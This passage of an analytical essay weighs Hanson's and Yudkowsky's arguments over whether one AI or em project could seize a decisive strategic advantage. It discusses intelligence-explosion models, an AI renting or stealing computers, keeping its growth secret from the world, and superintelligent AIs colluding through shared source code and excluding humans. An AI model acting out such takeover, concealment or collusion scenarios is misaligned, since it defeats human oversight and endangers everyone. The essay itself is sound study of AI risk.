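In the same debate, Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leaks reduce the lead because rivals copy whatever works, and shared standards make the leaks more useful. When firms buy from each other, the winner's suppliers gain too. But the lead grows if each win makes the next one easier, if a few design choices decide most of the quality, or if the first to arrive can grab something valuable and hold it easily. The list is a good guide to what to look for, but it doesn't include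 the strength of each effect, and an AI project could have several of the features that increase the lead.

Hanson thinks futurists tend to overlook trade. In a 1999 essay, parts of which he reposted during the debate, he criticised what he called dreams of autarky, such as space colonies that make everything they need or small machines that can build anything. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. An AI project that stopped trading would have to make its own chips, electricity and scientific instruments. If it kept trading, other people would share in its gains and learn something about how it achieved them.

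A project that did outgrow the world would also have to run something as large as the world economy. In his 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson compares the fear of a single dominant AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that each industry would end up with one main monopolist and that these monopolists would merge into a few giant firms. Most scholars no longer expect this. A firm gains by doing a task itself when the task needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to put into a contract. Otherwise, it usually does better to buy the service. In 2023 Hanson added that an AI that grew explosively would have to be extremely good at coordinating its own parts.

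Hanson's 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?* responds to the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with a limited task. Even if innovation comes in small steps, one system might do a great many jobs better than a collection of specialised ones. Rohin Shah, one of the critics Hanson quotes, expects this because machine learning systems trained on a whole task have tended to beat systems that engineers built from separate parts. Hanson thinks such critics ignore how often people have underestimated the difficulty of building huge firms and huge unstructured programs.

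Hanson's evidence comes from the history of firms, and he applies it to AI only by analogy. One reason for caution is that in his own em economy, speed and copying let firms grow larger than today's. An AI could presumably also be fast and copy itself, so the limits that keep human firms small might constrain it much less.

### Growth modes

Hanson also argues from the long run of economic history. In his account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, about every 1,000 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the rise of industry. Growth was fairly steady for a long time within each of these growth modes, but the shift to farming sped it up about 250 times and the shift to industry about 67 times.

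If the next change is of similar size, the economy will double every three to twelve weeks, a range that includes the one-month doubling time Hanson assumes for ems. In 2008 he thought the transition would take a few years at most. By 2023 he was a little more cautious, and expected a transition of roughly a decade followed by doublings every few months or faster. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence could change the world very abruptly, but they disagree about whether the change would start in one place and stay there.

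Hanson looks at who gained from earlier transitions. The first successful form of life seems to have left no trace of any rival, and humans gained an enormous lead over other animals. Farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller lead over their neighbours, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily. Foragers could learn to plant seeds and other countries could copy British factories, whereas a chimpanzee can't learn to talk by watching people. In 2023 he granted that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have had a single innovation behind them, but wrote that large parts of the world took off together and no tiny part wiped out the rest.

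The doubling times are estimates from real data, though the older ones must be very rough. The forecast is much less certain, since three modes give only two speed-ups to extrapolate from. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue. Yudkowsky objected that an AI able to redesign itself is too unlike farming or industry to belong in the same series. The claim about sharing is weaker still, because it rests on a handful of very different events. Hanson's own explanation, that leaks spread the gains, is plausible but gives no reason to think that gains will always spread more widely than the last time.

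Hanson expects ems to reverse the trend. In 2008 he wrote that they would cause much larger inequality than computers had. An em that almost works isn't much use, so a team that makes the last necessary advance could quickly go from having nothing to sell to having workers for nearly every job. If that advance was in modelling brain cells, and computers were already cheap, he thought that one group could suddenly gain enormous wealth. In 2014 he repeated that he could see a plausible story of sudden gain for ems, because they would move existing abilities from human brains into machines all at once, but he couldn't see one for other software.

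Hanson doesn't expect the first group to make ems to rule the world. In the scenario he described during the 2008 debate, dozens of groups try to make ems once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than $1 billion. When one group succeeds, its rivals attract huge investment. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the others could follow quickly and the leader would hardly be more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to make its ems cheaper, mostly through many small improvements, and would probably start selling them early even if this leaked some of its methods. Its owners might make trillions, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. He made an exception for a world that already had a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

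But a year is a long time in an economy that can double every month. If a leader with a thousandth of the world's output doubled monthly for a year while everyone else stood still, it would end up with about 80% of world output. Hanson has reasons to expect a smaller share. The first ems would be expensive, growth would take time to speed up, and a firm that sells ems makes its customers richer too. These reasons hold as long as the leader wants to trade. Hanson acknowledged that a group that thought it was in a total war might refuse to cooperate with anyone and use its lead to gain an overwhelming military advantage.

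## What Hanson's equilibrium reasoning assumes and what it shows

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson starts from a world in which ems are already cheap and asks what it looks like once markets have adjusted to them. He says little about leaders who might use an early advantage to win a war. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he told Andy Fitch that he had focused on the new era's equilibrium because it should be easier to understand than the transition.

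### How the method works

A market is in competitive equilibrium when nobody can gain by entering it, leaving it or changing price. An economist who reasons from equilibrium can skip most of the history, because the outcome doesn't depend on which city adopts ems first or which firms go bankrupt. As long as copying ems stays profitable, pay ends up near the cost of hardware.

Political power is harder to predict with equilibrium reasoning. Suppose ten governments divide up the em world, or one government owns all the land and power stations. In either case, clans competing for work will bid their pay down to about what it costs to run an em, so we couldn't tell from low wages alone how many governments there were. The number of governments depends on who got ahead early and what they did with their lead, which Hanson mostly skips.

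On each topic, Hanson takes a result that most experts in a field accept and works out what it implies for ems. He uses the answer that looks much more likely than the others if there is one, and otherwise tends to choose the simplest to analyse among those that look about equally likely. He told Fitch that supply and demand with little regulation was one of these simplifying assumptions, and compared making it to looking for lost keys under the lamppost because the light is there. He said theorists usually work this way. He also assumes that habits nobody can fully explain will continue, so he expects ems to swear as people do.

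In a passage quoted in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He expects the analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and to at least 10% overall. If the analysis is useless whenever the assumptions fail, these figures are consistent with about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold.

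According to the same review, many futurists prefer to write several scenarios because each added detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true. Ten independent details that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance of all coming true. Hanson's defence in the Fitch interview is that he almost never combines several uncertain details to reach a further conclusion, so most of the book would still hold if some of them were wrong. That seems fair for details such as swearing or the layout of cooling pipes. It is much less true of competition, because his predictions of low wages, dominant clans and cost-cutting firms all depend on it.

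### A model, a forecast and a preference

Calling Hanson's future "deliberately" multipolar could mean that he assumed many rival powers in his model for convenience, that he expects them, or that he wants them.

In his own summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that he usually assumes competitive markets with low regulation. He needs no evidence to make this a modelling assumption, just as a physicist needs none to start with a frictionless surface.

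Hanson also makes a forecast, which does need evidence, when he argues early in the book that strong worldwide control of reproduction is unlikely to appear soon. His main argument takes up only a few paragraphs of a book of more than 500 pages. For most of the book he assumes that clans compete, though after reading hundreds of pages about competing clans, a reader might easily think he had argued for that assumption at similar length.

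It is harder to say whether Hanson wants this future. He told Fitch, "I'm not trying to recommend this world," and he writes in the book that he mainly tries to foresee what will be, not what should be. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a 2017 review for the journal *Futures*, Seth Baum nevertheless called the book pro-em because Hanson proposes subsidies for technologies that would bring ems sooner. Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that he had tried not to take much of a position on the overall value of the em world, and that readers will always look for one. Baum has a point, since it would be strange to subsidise bringing ems sooner without thinking them good on balance. But the subsidies would have that effect whether one power or many ruled the ems, so they don't show that Hanson wants there to be many powers.

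His later blog posts are better evidence of that. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Guive Assadi from the Center for the Governance of AI, cites 2021 posts in which Hanson suggests that a world government might "rot". Organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to decay with age, and a world government would have no competitors to replace it when it did. That is a reason to prefer many powers, but it has no bearing on whether there will be many.

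### Why Hanson expects worldwide control to fail

Hanson's argument for the forecast starts from human fertility. In the chapters after the book's *Introduction*, he argues that evolution needs only variation and differential selection, meaning that some types leave more descendants than others, so it continues even if most people ignore the pressure to reproduce. He is responding to some writers who think humanity is escaping evolution and can now choose its own future, because people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Hanson argues that to stop evolution from shaping the future, people would have to control nearly all reproduction and enforce that control worldwide. Among ems, that would mean controlling copying.

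Hanson thinks weaker measures may not even be partial solutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law limits copying so that ems who obey it double in number every two months, while those who evade it double every month. If 1% of ems evade the law at the start, evaders will be the majority after about 13 months and make up about 98% of all ems after two years. A stricter law would speed this up. If it banned copying altogether and the same 1% ignored it, they would be the majority in less than seven months.

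The example leaves out the police. If they shut down about 30% of the evaders every month, evaders would stay at 1% of the population. Enforcement could be imperfect but would have to reach everywhere, because a single city that refused to take part could fill up with copies. It would also get harder over time, because the evaders who survived each round and went on copying themselves would be the best at hiding.

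In Hanson's own scenario, the surveillance this would take looks easier to manage than he thinks. He suggests that police could have spurs search private information and report only violations, which would make intrusive searches easier to accept. Ems also need chips, power and cooling, so a government that controlled these supplies could limit copying without watching every em. It would still need the cooperation of every place that could build a chip factory.

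The argument also concerns a very demanding kind of control, the power to limit copying. Bostrom's singleton must be able to prevent threats to its own rule, but it could do that while letting clans copy themselves until wages fell to the cost of hardware. Hanson gives good reasons to think that a weak authority could not hold back copying for long, but much less reason to rule out an authority that wins a monopoly of force and then leaves the labour market alone.

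His remaining evidence comes from present institutions. He grants that people have become much better at coordinating over time, but thinks they are nowhere near the level that global control would require. Assadi gives an example that fits this view. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold aid from a country that seems to be building nuclear weapons, but it can't force the country to stop. This is good evidence about the next few decades, but weaker evidence about a world that may be a century away, where government officials think a thousand times faster than today's.

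One of Hanson's own extrapolations seems to suggest that ems could coordinate on a much larger scale than people do now. Foragers mostly lived in bands of 20 to 50 people and farmers in communities of 500 to 2,000, while most people now live in metropolitan regions of 100,000 to 10 million. Each era's typical community size has been roughly the square of the previous era's, so if the pattern continued, the next would be about a trillion. Hanson expects many billions of ems and perhaps trillions, so a single community of that size could include most of them. He calls patterns like this a weak basis for expectations, and a community of a trillion might have no single ruler. But if ems could live and work together on that scale, it is less obvious that worldwide coordination would remain infeasible.

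Distance would not stop them either, at least on Earth. A signal takes about a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the planet, which feels like about a minute to a kilo-em. Hanson expects distance to divide our descendants eventually, once they have spread so far that a reply from another galaxy takes a billion years while local fashions change every decade. Even then, he allows that one government might span the universe, or that many immovable local governments might all enforce similar rules.

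Hanson also leaves open the possibility of a single controller in the em era. Near the end of the book, he briefly discusses a list of variations on his main scenario. Most would change details of em life, such as smaller cities or older workers, but the list also includes stronger global governance and laws that restrict em copying. He therefore sets a single controller aside as less likely and harder to analyse, without trying to prove that one is impossible.

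### Caplan's objections

Caplan, who had called monthly doubling the book's craziest claim, later wrote on Econlib that many kinds of bottlenecks would keep the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them, and growth sped up enormously. He suspected that Caplan would also have given manned flight almost no chance in 1850. This is a good answer to the claim that bottlenecks will never give way, but it doesn't support a doubling time of a month over one of a year, since the history doesn't show how far they can give way.

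In the same reply, Hanson asked whether Caplan really believed that the obstacles would last even when removing them might let a city or nation quickly "dominate the world". Such a strong incentive makes fast growth more believable, but it fits poorly with a forecast of many powers because it assumes that the first place to remove the obstacles could dominate everyone else.

Caplan's other main objection is to Hanson's frequent assumption that ems, as copies of people, will behave as people do. If employers copy only the docile workaholics whom Caplan called "robot-like" on Econlib, facts about ordinary people would be a poor guide to ems. In an answer Hanson quotes in *My Questions For Bryan*, Caplan said standard theories are "not enough to even get started", because none of them predicts which people will be emulated.

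He also expected employers to treat ems as slaves. In another post, Econlib (2016), he imagined an employer who makes a few dozen copies of a worker, gives them life-or-death incentives, and records how much they achieve. The employer can then demand as much from every other copy, under threat of pain.

Hanson answered that competition selects the most productive workers, so the best guide to ems is the most productive people alive today, who are neither robot-like nor driven by fear of torture. In the studies he knew, threats of pain seemed to help only with the most routine and physical work. He accepted that ems might be somewhat more submissive than people today and work longer hours. But men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson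 added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

Hanson's evidence on productivity comes mostly from workers who can quit. Caplan replied that employers avoid using pain on free workers because they would leave, and that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked under the threat of execution. But he accepted that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive. That concession helps Hanson's case, since an em economy would have little use for workers who were easy to control through fear but produced less per hour of hardware.

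Hanson and Caplan then tried to measure how much of the book depends on this dispute. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan graded 23 quotations from them and judged the book 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the quotations, mostly because he thought Caplan had misread them or hadn't judged them. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Six of those 12 disagreements came from his view that ems would be like robots, and without those six the figure would drop to about 31%. Five pages are a small sample, and each man had an interest in the result. But by Hanson's count, nearly a third of the 19 claims depend on what kind of people the ems are copied from.

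If ems are robot-like, Caplan expects humans to remain in charge of politics and business, so clans would not be political actors. The audit, Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, also takes up Hanson's idea that nations would merge with a few huge em cities. Caplan thought that robot-like ems might lead to free-trade zones but not to mergers of nations, especially if the em era lasted only a couple of years. His em world would have human owners and today's countries in place of Hanson's clans and city-states, and it would still have no single controller.

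### Baum and the missing politics

In his review, Baum praised the book's detail and its use of social science. His general criticism was that Hanson's personal outlook shows, and that "different authors would often reach different conclusions" from the same starting point.

One of Baum's examples was Hanson's claim that ems would gain from living in large cities, for which Hanson cites an article about Amazon's data centres. Baum pointed out that the data centres could be large without em cities being large. Hanson replied that he was surprised anyone would doubt the claim, since economists understand many of the forces that make cities grow and ems would escape most travel congestion. His reply is convincing about cities in general, even if the citation was a poor one.

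Baum also noted that Hanson gives a lot of space to prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson has promoted them for many years, and Baum thought Hanson had built his own hopes for a better-run society into the em world. Hanson replied that futurists imagine better machines but forget that institutions can improve too, and that strong competition should make ems adopt whatever works.

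This reply creates a difficulty for Hanson's own forecast, because treaties, inspections and international courts are institutions too. If ems become much better at running firms, cities and legal systems, they may also become better at making and enforcing global agreements. Hanson could answer that competition rewards firms for being well run, not for solving problems that everyone shares. That seems right but incomplete. A group of cities that learned to act together would have an advantage over cities that didn't, so competition could reward coordination among some of them, and the group could grow.

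Other reviewers found too little about rights and government. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times*, quoted in Hanson's *FT Reviews Age of Em*, wrote that Hanson was most "tentative and brief" on some of the most profound questions because he had set out to focus on what he could predict. The sociologist Steve Fuller asked what legal standing humans would have among ems and suggested formally including humans in the ems' legal system. Hanson replied that his comparison of humans to retirees already assumed that both groups would share legal and political institutions.

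The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Washington Monthly, doubted that competition finds the most efficient arrangements as quickly as Hanson's reasoning requires. Firms today do grow alike in some ways, but Farrell attributed this at least as much to politics and people's preference for others like themselves as to the discovery of what works best. He also thought that Hanson gives markets priority and expects them to tame or push aside hierarchy. He offered as an alternative the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which rulers reshape and break emulated minds to build vast hierarchies. The novels are not evidence that such a world is likely, but they show that someone can start with ems and arrive at a very different society.

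Hanson's best answer to Farrell is his argument in the book that the em world would get rid of unproductive firms and habits faster than ours does. Copying makes this plausible for work, since copies of a successful team can replace its rivals within days. It is less plausible for governments, because a badly run city with an army doesn't have to give way to a well-run one.

Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, pressed this point. Hanson's longest discussion of war takes up two and a half pages, in which he expects poverty to make ems more warlike, age to make them less so, and big cities to bring fewer small wars but more big ones. Musgrave thought ems would have plenty to fight over, because they care about status, loyalty to their clans and ownership of ideas, all of which are hard to divide in a settlement. Fighting requires organisation, and it could produce central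 authorities with the power to coerce. At that point, he wrote, Hanson would need an account of the state. This is probably the most important gap for the question of control, because a theory of markets can't predict how many states will survive a series of big wars.

### Whether competition or choice decides the long run

Assadi takes up the long-run version of Hanson's argument and asks whether humanity will have an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same area, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. After thousands of years, nearly everybody farmed, although nobody had chosen it for humanity as a whole.

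Assadi describes three things that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage. Many separate powers could agree to ban them and keep to the agreement, as countries did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could live as it liked and ignore its rivals. Remoteness protected the way of life of some island hunter-gatherers in this way until ships could reach them.

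Only one of these, a world government, involves a single controller. A world of many powers could therefore still choose its future, if the powers cooperated well or were safe from each other. Hanson's scenario combines the claim that nobody rules the em world with the claim that competition decides how ems live, but the first can be true without the second.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, then its probability is at least

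P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who gives each of these a probability of 70% must put the chance of an evolutionary future at 34% or more. Someone who thinks each safeguard will probably appear, and gives each absence only 40%, must still put it above 6%. These figures apply only if humanity avoids extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers. The formula mainly shows that a person has to be very confident about at least one of the safeguards to dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future. It gives no similar support to Hanson's view that competition will probably win.

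The paper's historical evidence on world government is mixed. Like Bostrom, Assadi notes that human organisations have long been growing, but he adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Uneven growth could change that. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% as it industrialised, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country that already has 15% to something like 95%. Hanson's em economy would grow much faster than industrial Britain, so whether one country could dominate depends heavily on whether many places would speed up at the same time.

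Agreements between rivals often fail because neither side can prove how strong it is without giving away secrets, or because neither can commit to keeping its word. Ems might solve the first problem with what Hanson calls a "safe," in which spurs of two ems share everything they know but only a single yes or no comes out. Two hostile cities could use one to find out whether they should settle, without either learning the other's plans.

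But they would have to trust whoever built the safe. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants had to hide a cheat inside software for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program seemed to work properly but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Safes would help even less against broken promises, because a city that gained from a settlement could still use its new strength to demand more.

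Escaping competition later might also be too late to undo its effects. Assadi points out that competition can change what people value, so whoever finally gains the power to choose will want different things from their predecessors. An em era of two years would be long enough for this, since a kilo-em would experience it as about two thousand years. If a world government formed at the end of the era, its leaders would probably come from the clans that had been most willing to copy themselves and work for low pay.

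## The case that one AI project would win

Yudkowsky expects one AI project to win long before anything like Hanson's em economy could develop. He thinks the first AI that can keep improving its own thinking will pull ahead so quickly that rivals, markets and governments will have little effect on the outcome. Bostrom argues more cautiously that the first group to build a superintelligent machine might be able to take control of the world. Neither argument depends on ems, though an em world would face the same danger if somebody built such an AI.

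### Returns on reinvested thinking

In the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published together, Yudkowsky explained his main idea with the example of a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If the owner spends the $500 every year, after 40 years he has collected $20,000 and still owns the bond. If he reinvests each payment in more bonds at the same rate, he owns about $70,000 worth of bonds by then.

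Yudkowsky thinks an AI could improve its own mind in a way humans have not been able to. Farming and science made people far more productive, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger or better-designed brain, so the same kind of brain has done all the research. An AI could use its gains to improve its mind, and the better mind would find the next improvement sooner.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with computer chips, whose power was then doubling about every 18 months. Suppose the engineers who design the chips are uploads who run on them. The first doubling takes 18 months, but the engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. The first ten doublings take just under three years, and the next ten take about a day. He did not think this would happen. He had assumed that the engineers' robots sped up as much as their minds did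 and that physical limits were still far off. The example also made minds faster but not better, and he thought better minds were the most important change.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. For an AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers raise an AI's ability by 10 points. If k is 0.5, the AI adds 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and its total gain never passes 20. For any k below 1, the total gain approaches

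10 / (1 − k),

which is 100 points if k is 0.9. If k is 1.2, the AI adds 12 points, then 14.4, and the total passes 250 by the tenth round and 1,800 by the twentieth.

The length of each round matters as much as k. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes, because it depended on a few neutrons that were released late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by a tenth of a percent every hour becomes about 6,300 times better in a year, more than it would gain from a single hundredfold improvement that took the whole year. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to start by rewriting its software and renting or stealing computers, since new chip factories take years to build.

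If k is below 1, progress slows to a stop. If it is slightly above 1, the whole economy speeds up gradually, which Yudkowsky takes to be roughly Hanson's view. If it is well above 1 and the rounds are short, one system's abilities grow explosively. Yudkowsky expects few AIs to improve at a steady, moderate pace, because an AI just below the threshold needs only a little more ability or hardware to cross it.

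Yudkowsky's main evidence for a high k comes from human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the fossil record gives no sign that evolution needed ten times as long for each further step. He argues that if blind selection kept getting good returns from the same crude methods, a designer that becomes cleverer with each step should do far better. This is some evidence that minds a little below the human level are not hard to improve, but weaker evidence about minds above it. Yudkowsky accepts that the returns are hard to measure.

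He also pointed to flaws in human thinking, such as scientists' habits of chasing false leads and clinging to silly ideas. In 2008 he guessed that correcting such faults would make the mental part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that seeing a flaw doesn't show how much work it would take to fix, since he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

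Hanson's more general answer is that economies already reinvest in better tools. Dozens of factors speed each other up in a growing economy, and the usual result is steady exponential growth. A model with only two such factors can easily produce infinite growth, but to speed up growth like that in a real economy, the feedback between them would have to be stronger than everything that slows it down. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be new, but noted that dozens of new factors had come and gone over the past few million years, while growth had jumped only three times.

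Yudkowsky thinks this history is weak evidence about AI, because none of the earlier loops improved the researchers' brains. He made the same complaint about Hanson's model of em growth, in which new computers only run more workers. He argued that the same hardware could run faster, larger or better-designed minds, and that no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human. Hanson replied that every model leaves out important factors and that he had not meant to call these negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omissions made Hanson's growth estimates predictably too low. He could not say by how much, because he had no measurement of k.

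### Effort and resistance

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, splits the problem into two parts. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom expects effort to rise once an AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and people. Later the system may reach what he calls the crossover, after which it supplies most of the effort itself.

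Suppose effort after the crossover is proportional to the system's ability. If recalcitrance stays the same, ability doubles at a steady rate. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling is quicker than the last. If it rises in proportion to ability, the two cancel out and the system gains the same amount every month. If it rises faster than that, progress slows down even as the system gets smarter. The formula is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict how fast an AI would improve without separate facts about recalcitrance.

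Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent, might be low. An AI might lack only one key insight and improve greatly once somebody found it. It might quickly read the whole internet, and its owners might buy far more computers for it. He concludes that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't rule out decades.

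Grace doubted this because she expected developers to use cheap hardware and the internet's text well before their systems reached human level, which would leave none of these gains for later. She was right about the text, since developers now train language models on much of the internet from the start. She also thought the crossover might be a long way off for any one project. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company would save only 0.05% of their time. In Yudkowsky's terms, k would be about 0.005.

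More effort may not help as much as Bostrom supposes. Grace found surprisingly little connection between government funding for renewable energy, which rose sharply around 1980 and then fell, and the rate of progress. Evidence from one technology isn't conclusive, and governments may have paid for work that took decades to produce results.

Hanson thinks recalcitrance rises because intelligence is made up of thousands of separate parts, and a breakthrough in one kind of task leaves the rest as hard as before. In the 2008 debate he estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required growth of over twenty factors of ten, because the AI would start out less capable than one person and would have to outdo billions. Yudkowsky replied that after some years of ordinary progress, a hundredfold to millionfold improvement might be enough for the AI to develop advanced nanotechnology. Their estimates differ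 partly because Hanson was measuring something like economic output, while Yudkowsky thought that a clever enough mind could gain enormous power while its output was still small.

### From a lead to control

Fast improvement gives one project control only if other projects can't share in it. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that programmers almost never moved what one AI had learned into another, because the programs were too different. It was easier to collect the same data and train the new program on it. Improvements would therefore stay with the AI that made them. Hanson expected successful methods to reduce the number of designs, which would make copying easier.

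By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved a little towards Hanson's view. He accepted that knowledge spreads between countries, which is why China could grow at about 8% a year while richer Australia grew at about 3%. Chimpanzees, by contrast, never received the genes that improved human brains. He had also noticed that chess programs improved faster once their authors shared the code. He still expected one winner, mostly because he expected very high returns on reinvestment.

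The faster AI improves, the bigger the advantage a given head start provides. If a rival follows the leader's path a week behind, and ability doubles every month, the leader is only about 18% more capable. If ability doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable, and the rival might be too late even if it knows exactly what to do.

A project also has to keep its lead secret or defend it. Yudkowsky thought his argument would still work if the explosion took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that people have kept secrets for two years before. In 2023, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of Hanson's later posts, argued that a superintelligent AI could overcome most such obstacles. A commenter, apparently Hanson, objected that the AI becomes superintelligent only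 after the explosion, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice the early growth. This is a good objection, but owners could also miss the danger through carelessness or carry on because they wanted to win.

Carl Shulman, a guest writer in the 2008 debate, thought a project could pull ahead in the same way with ems. Once running an em engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the project can fill its computers with copies of its best staff. Each improvement in the software lets the same computers run more engineers, who find the next improvement sooner. A government that took over the project could give it a large part of the country's computers, enough to run many millions of copies.

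Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. Using an em for its own research costs the project the rent that em would have earned, and anyone else with money can pay for research too. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. These replies work if the leader sells its ems, but Shulman pointed out that rivals can't buy em researchers at any price while the leader keeps the design to itself.

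Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete control of the world. Whoever held that lead could form a singleton by stopping anyone else from catching up. Yudkowsky thinks most goals would give the holder a reason to gather more power, because energy and matter are useful whether one wants to fill space with happy people or with giant cheesecakes.

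The size of the lead a project would need is harder to estimate. Readers discussed this in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another guide in the series. One reader thought a project would not need to outproduce the rest of the world, since controlling the armies of the northern hemisphere might be more than enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that even at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. Someone else mentioned Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. European diseases and large numbers of local allies helped them, but an AI might also find allies.

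The holder of such a lead might also decide not to use it. The United States alone had atomic bombs in 1945 and did not try to take over the world. Bostrom thinks human caution is part of the reason. A government would probably not gamble on an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI that judged its options only by their average result might.

In 2008 Hanson questioned whether evolution would produce creatures that take such gambles. If family lines keep accepting even odds of tripling their wealth or losing everything, their average wealth rises, but only one line in 1,024 survives ten bets. Selection may therefore favour more caution. This is a reasonable point about ems, whose minds come from evolved humans, but engineers could build an AI with a very different attitude to risk. Hanson also admitted that he would take unlimited power if he expected somebody worse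 to take it if he didn't. If many people reasoned that way, few would decline to use a decisive advantage.

### AI modelled on the brain

Bostrom also objects to ems in particular, because researchers have to learn a good deal about brains to make one, and AI developers can use what they learn. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that work on emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude, distorted version of a human mind. Neuromorphic AI borrows from the brain's design without copying any particular person.

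Hanson's own view of ems partly supports this objection. He thinks an em that almost works has little value, but an AI developer could profit from a partial result, such as how one part of the brain learns from very few examples. Progress in brain science would then help AI long before it produced a working em. The risk is presumably greatest if cheap computers arrive after good scans and cell models, because AI developers could then study the scans and models for years before anyone could afford to run an em.

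Hanson answers by assuming that engineers could copy a whole brain but not take out useful parts. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He has described the brain as undocumented spaghetti code that nobody designed for upgrades. But he also thought somebody was bound to try altering uploads to make them more intelligent, and that the altered uploads would then alter themselves further. Brain research so far can't show who is right, because nobody has had a complete working model of a human brain to experiment on.

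Even if ems come first, other AI might follow very soon. Bostrom expects emulations to become easier to improve once the first ones work, because most of the remaining work would be on software rather than scanning. Ems running about a thousand times faster than humans could also speed up the research. Hanson doesn't deny that ems would eventually give way to something else. In 2008 he wrote that people might become ems first and later move the contents of their minds into new designs.

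A very short em era would be a problem for Hanson's forecast, though, because factories can't speed up as much as minds can. If superior AI arrived three months after cheap ems, a kilo-em would have lived through 250 years, enough time for new customs and loyalties to form. But if hardware doubled every month, there would be only eight times as much of it, compared with about a thousand times after ten months. Wages might still be well above the cost of hardware, and the clans he expects to dominate might still be small.

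### Whether several AIs would stay separate

The world could also end up with a single controller if several AIs became superintelligent at about the same time and joined together. Yudkowsky suggested that AIs might cooperate much better than people do, because they could read each other's source code and check that a partner would keep its promises. Humans could not offer the same proof, so the AIs might leave them out of any agreement. If the AIs replaced themselves with one system that pursued an agreed mixture of their goals, they would form a singleton even though no project had won the race.

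Hanson doubts that large organisations hold together easily. When he and Yudkowsky argued about em projects, he noted that conglomerates tend to suffer from clumsy internal dealings and usually do better if their owners break them up. He argued that if merging saved as much as Yudkowsky's reasoning implied, firms would already have formed huge cooperatives. Yudkowsky thinks this treats AIs too much like people. He argues that humans compete because they evolved to, while the ants in a colony and the cells in a brain share genes and mostly work together.

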